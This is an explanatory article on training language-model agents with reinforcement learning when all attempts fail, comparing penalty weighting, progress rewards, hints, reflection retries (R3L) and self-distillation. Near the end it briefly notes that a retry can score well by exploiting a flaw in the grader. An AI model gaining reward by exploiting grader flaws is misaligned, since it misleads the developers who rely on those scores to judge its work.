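Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the method had a single-attempt accuracy of 10.9% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, compared with 10.0% when trained with GRPO. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 18 problems instead of 16. These differences are small, and they may not come only from groups that all failed, because the method also changes how the model learns from mixed groups.

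Feng and colleagues give wrong answers different penalties according to the model's confidence. They measure confidence, *c*, as the typical probability that the model gave each token of its answer. In an all-failed group, the penalty is proportional to

c / (D − c),

where *D* is twice the highest confidence in the group. Suppose two wrong answers have confidences of 0.8 and 0.4. Then *D* is 1.6, and the penalties are 1 and 0.33 before scaling. The program subtracts the average, so the first answer has a negative advantage and the second a positive one. Training therefore makes the less confident answer more likely, even though it is also wrong.

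The method can help when a model keeps making the same mistake confidently and needs to explore. On the MATH benchmark, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 67.1% to 68.6%. But confidence is a poor indicator of which failed attempt came closer to succeeding. For example, if an agent opened the wrong menu with little confidence, the method would encourage it to do so again.

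In RetroAgent, Zhang and colleagues instead rank failures by the model's own estimate of the share of subtasks each attempt completed. They add a reward for any amount by which this estimate exceeds the model's best average success rate on that task. If the model has never succeeded, that rate is 0, so an attempt with estimated progress of 0.75 gets a higher reward than one with 0.25, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

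With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO alone reached 77.3% on ALFWorld and 11.2% on Sokoban, while the better version of RetroAgent reached 95.6% and 38.3%. The agent can still read stored lessons during testing, so these gains reflect both the lessons and the progress reward.

A wrong estimate could also reinforce the wrong strategy. If an attempt that uses the styles panel has the highest progress score among eight failures at the font task, training will make the agent more likely to use that panel again. One version of RetroAgent trains the model to judge its attempts better by rewarding it for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded. However, the formula multiplies this reward by the task's own reward, so the model gets no reward for recognising a failure that scores 0.

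### What penalties cannot teach

Lowering the probability of every sampled attempt makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts, but doesn't show it what to do instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts the font task by using the styles panel 90% of the time, editing the text directly 9% of the time and opening the program-wide options, which is the correct approach, 1% of the time. All eight attempts use the styles panel, and training halves the probability of that choice. If the other two choices stay in the same proportion to each other, direct editing rises to 49.5% and opening the program-wide options rises to 5.5%.

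The correct approach is now more likely, but most of the freed probability has gone to another mistake. If the model had given the correct approach a probability of one in a million, it would still almost never try it. Ruling out one answer is quite informative when a question has four options, but much less so for an agent that can click, type and write code, because it has vastly more alternatives.

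*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can become unstable when most attempts fail. The updates then mostly make the tokens in failed attempts less likely, and the probability taken from them spreads across the vocabulary. The model's output becomes more random instead of moving toward a solution. The penalties also apply to correct steps. If all eight attempts opened the right document before going wrong, penalising each whole attempt also makes the model less likely to open that document.

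### Making the task easier with hints or partial solutions

A developer can also provide enough help for some attempts to succeed, then train on the resulting mix of successes and failures. This requires information that the failed attempts do not contain.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write the hints. It is used only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, and it writes four hints based on the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution. The first model makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the group of attempts made with the best hint replaces the original group in training.

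A hint can raise the success rate by giving away much of the solution, but the model may then learn little that it can use without a hint. For a geometry problem about a moving point, one hint suggested expressing the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. A longer hint defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The longer hint raised the success rate to 38%, compared with 13% for the shorter one, but left less for the model to work out.

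Xia and colleagues therefore favour hints that lead to solutions the model might have written anyway. For a successful attempt τ, "hint reliance" is

log(probability of τ with the hint) − log(probability of τ without it).

If ρ is the average reliance of successful attempts and p_h is the success rate with the hint, they prove that the success rate without it is at least

p_h × exp(−ρ).

With p_h = 0.5, a reliance of 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 18% without the hint, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.3%. In practice, the score used to choose hints is reliance divided by the length of the attempt, so it does not carry this guarantee.

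The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 44.2%, compared with 41.1% for GRPO and 42.7% for the same method without the reliance term. Llama-3.2-3B reached 24.6%, compared with 21.9% for GRPO. But each training step took 2.6 times as long as with GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama. The comparison used the same number of steps, so it does not show what GRPO would have achieved with the extra time.

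Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and has it write the rest. A longer beginning makes the problem easier, so a program adjusts the length during training to keep the success rate near 50%. At that rate, almost every group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures. Over roughly the last fifth of training, the program reduces the length to zero so that the model practises solving problems without help. The model earns no reward for the supplied text.

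On hard mathematics problems not seen in training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy with the same amount of training computation. That amount excludes the one-time measurement of how much help the model needed.

For the font task, the equivalent would be to start the agent with the program-wide options already open. That could be very effective, but someone has to know to start it there.

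### Training on successes that reflection produced

Reflection can sometimes provide the missing success. A model diagnoses a failed attempt and tries again with the diagnosis, and if that works, the developer trains it to reach the same result without reading the diagnosis. R3L, which Shi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, works as follows with a group of eight:

1. The model makes four ordinary attempts.
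2. It reflects on each attempt, describing the cause of any failure, a correction and the turn at which the trouble began.
3. It restarts from that turn with the diagnosis in its prompt, which produces up to four retries.
4. The training program joins the original start of the attempt to the corrected ending and removes the diagnosis.
5. It compares the scores and updates the model only on what happened from the restart onward. The steps before the restart are the same in both versions, so they do not explain the difference.

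In one shopping example, the agent bought an item without checking its details. The diagnosis located the error at turn 2 and included advice to check attributes and prices before buying. If the retry succeeds, training makes the agent more likely to check even without that advice in the prompt.

Failures may still outnumber successes, so the method multiplies positive advantages by 3. It also sets the advantage of the highest-scoring attempts in a group to 3. Taken literally, this rule would reward every attempt and retry in a group where all of them scored 0, because they all tie for the highest score, so a program using it needs an exception.

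A diagnosis can be useful even if most retries still fail. If it raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 20%, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four retries will succeed. But if all the retries fail too, the method has no successful attempt to train the model on.

With Qwen2.5-7B, retries scored higher than the original attempts 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld, 36.5% on WebShop and 19.6% on ScienceWorld. These rates cover all of training, including tasks the model could already sometimes solve. There is also no retry baseline, so some retries may have succeeded by luck. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially struggled to write useful corrections. This is a problem here because a model that fails every attempt may also be bad at explaining why.

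An ablation with the smaller model suggests that reflection matters more on some tasks than on others. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.474 |
| R3L without reflection and retries | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.721 |

Without reflection, the method kept more than four-fifths of its gain over GRPO on ALFWorld, so that gain must have come mainly from other changes, such as the extra weight on successes. On WebShop and GSM8K, it lost most of its gain.

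R3L also trains the model to write diagnoses, using those that were followed by a higher-scoring retry. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) introduced a related method that, according to Shi and colleagues, rewards the words of a reflection when the retry succeeds. This teaches the model to write more useful reflections, while R3L mainly teaches it to act correctly without one.

### Learning to predict the failure

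R3L needs at least one retry to score higher than another attempt. Self-distillation can avoid this requirement. It gives extra information to one copy of a model, the teacher, and trains another copy, the student, to match the teacher's predictions, so the student learns to respond as if it had that information. Earlier versions, including one by Hübotter and colleagues (2026), gave the teacher a correct solution or feedback. The version that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison took the extra information from a successful attempt, so it could not use an all-failed group either.

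Their own method, Self-Retrospection Distillation, trains the model to predict what will go wrong before it starts:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a task.
2. For each failure, it reads the attempt, the output of any tools and the correct answer. It then writes down one to three specific errors, each with a general rule and a small example.
3. It merges the diagnoses into a short list of recurring errors.
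4. The student sees only the task, the available tools and the rules of the environment. It predicts the errors that an agent is likely to make.
5. The teacher, a copy of the same model, reads the diagnoses as well. At each token of the student's prediction, it supplies the probabilities that it would give to the next token.
6. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

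L = average over attempts of Σ D(T, S).

The sum runs over the tokens in the student's prediction. *T* and *S* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and *D* measures how much they differ. With *M* as the average of *T* and *S*, the researchers use

D(T, S) = ½ KL(T ‖ M) + ½ KL(S ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P / Q).

Suppose the student is describing a likely error and has two candidates for the next word. It gives "loop" a probability of 0.8 and "state" 0.2. The teacher has seen that the failed programs stored the wrong state, so it gives "loop" 0.3 and "state" 0.7. The difference, *D*, is about 0.13, and reducing it makes the student more likely to write "state". *D* would be 0 if both gave the same probabilities.

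This loss does not depend on rewards, so it can update the model even when every attempt receives the same reward. The researchers add it to GRPO's loss with a weight of 0.01. They expect training on the predictions to improve the agent's actions because the same model weights produce both. The agent does not need to write out its predictions when it is later used.

### An example with eight failures

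In one programming problem, the 2-billion-parameter model received a string of As, Bs and question marks. It had to count the ways to replace the question marks so that no stretch of a given length was a palindrome (a string that reads the same in both directions). All eight of its attempts failed, so it could learn nothing from them through GRPO.

Four attempts reached the text limit without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed call. The other three used an algorithm that tracked the wrong information and kept running code until they reached the eight-turn limit. The longest of these printed 0 for every sample, although the first answer should have been 1. Its program kept adding to a string instead of keeping only the last few characters, and never read the input string.

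Before seeing any attempt, the model had predicted that a solver might try every replacement by brute force. After the failures, its merged list of diagnoses instead included changing the fixed letters when filling in question marks and setting up the algorithm's starting states incorrectly. These errors were closer to what happened in the three attempts that ran an algorithm. But merging the diagnoses can lose the cause of most of the failures. The list omitted running out of text, which had affected five of the eight attempts.

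Some lessons are about the environment rather than the algorithm. In another group, several programs hard-coded the sample input instead of reading the real input, so they passed the samples but failed the hidden tests. The model could not easily predict this from the problem alone. Across several training runs, 29.9% of failure diagnoses mentioned the tools or the required format when the model's earlier prediction had not. A keyword search counted these mentions, so the figure does not measure how many were correct.

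### How much did this help when nearly every group failed?

In the programming experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained without discarding any groups, although every attempt failed in 98% of the 2-billion-parameter model's groups. With GRPO alone, that model's success rate on the training problems peaked at 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. In a separate run with Self-Retrospection Distillation and the same number of attempts, its success rate reached 60.6%.

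This large difference shows that a model can start learning even when GRPO almost never has a mixed group. But the 60.6% success rate was measured during training, not on new problems. The extra predictions and diagnoses also require computation that GRPO alone does not.

The method may have worked mainly by producing enough successes for GRPO to start learning. If every problem had the same success rate, a rate of about 0.25% would result in 98% of groups failing entirely. Raising that rate to 5% would make 34% of groups mixed. If this explanation is right, even rough advice, such as to run the code earlier and write less, might have been enough. The experiment does not separate the effect of this initial increase in successes from the effect of accurate diagnoses.

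The paper's larger set of results does not answer the question either, because the researchers discarded every group with equal rewards, including those in which every attempt failed. Adding the method to GRPO raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy in mathematics from 55.1% to 64.6% and its success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from 77.1% to 78.3%, but these gains came from tasks with mixed outcomes.

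The method also uses information from outside the failed attempts, because the model has the correct answer when it writes the diagnoses. Its instructions forbid it to repeat the answer, but the teacher reads the diagnoses, so the answer can influence the training even if it never appears in the text. For the font task, an equivalent teacher might have information that the program-wide setting should have changed, which an agent with only eight scores of zero lacks.

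### Is a wrong diagnosis harder to remove from the weights?

A wrong diagnosis is probably easier to remove from a note than from a model's weights, because a developer can read the note, test the agent without it and delete it. The weights have no separate entry for the diagnosis that the developer could delete. Going back to an earlier copy of the model removes the mistake, but also everything useful the model has learned since. Further training can also correct it, if someone notices the mistake and has better examples.

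A change to the weights can affect any task, while a note directly affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. However, agents can recreate a deleted note.

Zhang and colleagues argue that later updates can correct a wrong prediction used in training, but a wrong prediction that the agent writes before acting affects the whole attempt. In their example, the task was to put two credit cards in an armchair. The agent could carry only one object at a time, but the model wrongly predicted that the chair could hold only one.

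The experiment tested only part of this argument. It had four trained models write down their predictions before acting on ALFWorld. One improved by 5 percentage points, and the other three changed by at most 1.4 points (11 successes in 800 attempts). Writing predictions down therefore did little harm on average, but the experiment did not measure how easily training can remove a wrong prediction.

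Later updates may not always correct the error. In an all-failed group, GRPO's part of the update is zero, so only the diagnosis determines how the weights change. If the model misdiagnoses the task in the same way each time, each update can strengthen the mistake, and no reward counteracts it until an attempt succeeds. Zhang and colleagues warn that training a model on its own hindsight can reinforce its errors. This resembles entrenchment through memory, except that clearing the agent's context would not help, because the error is in the weights.

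The diagnoses are also imperfect. In the credit-card task, four attempts each searched only drawers or only cabinets. The resulting lesson was to search all the known furniture, which an agent limited to eight actions cannot do. A better lesson would have been to search more than one type of furniture.

Self-distillation can also damage a model. In the same experiments, training Qwen3.5-9B with the earlier form of self-distillation lowered its accuracy on HotPotQA from 67.9% to 62.4%. A run that also included Self-Retrospection Distillation reached 78.6%. This is evidence that the combination prevented the damage, but because that run used the new method from the beginning, it doesn't show whether the method can repair a model that is already damaged.

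R3L has a stronger safeguard because it rewards a correction only if the retry scores well. A wrong diagnosis will usually lead to another failure. However, a retry can also score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and the model would then learn from a diagnosis that did not deserve credit.

These experiments do not compare how hard it is to remove the same wrong lesson from memory and from weights. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to keep a new diagnosis as a note while every attempt is failing. A developer can train on it once attempts with the note succeed more often than attempts without it.
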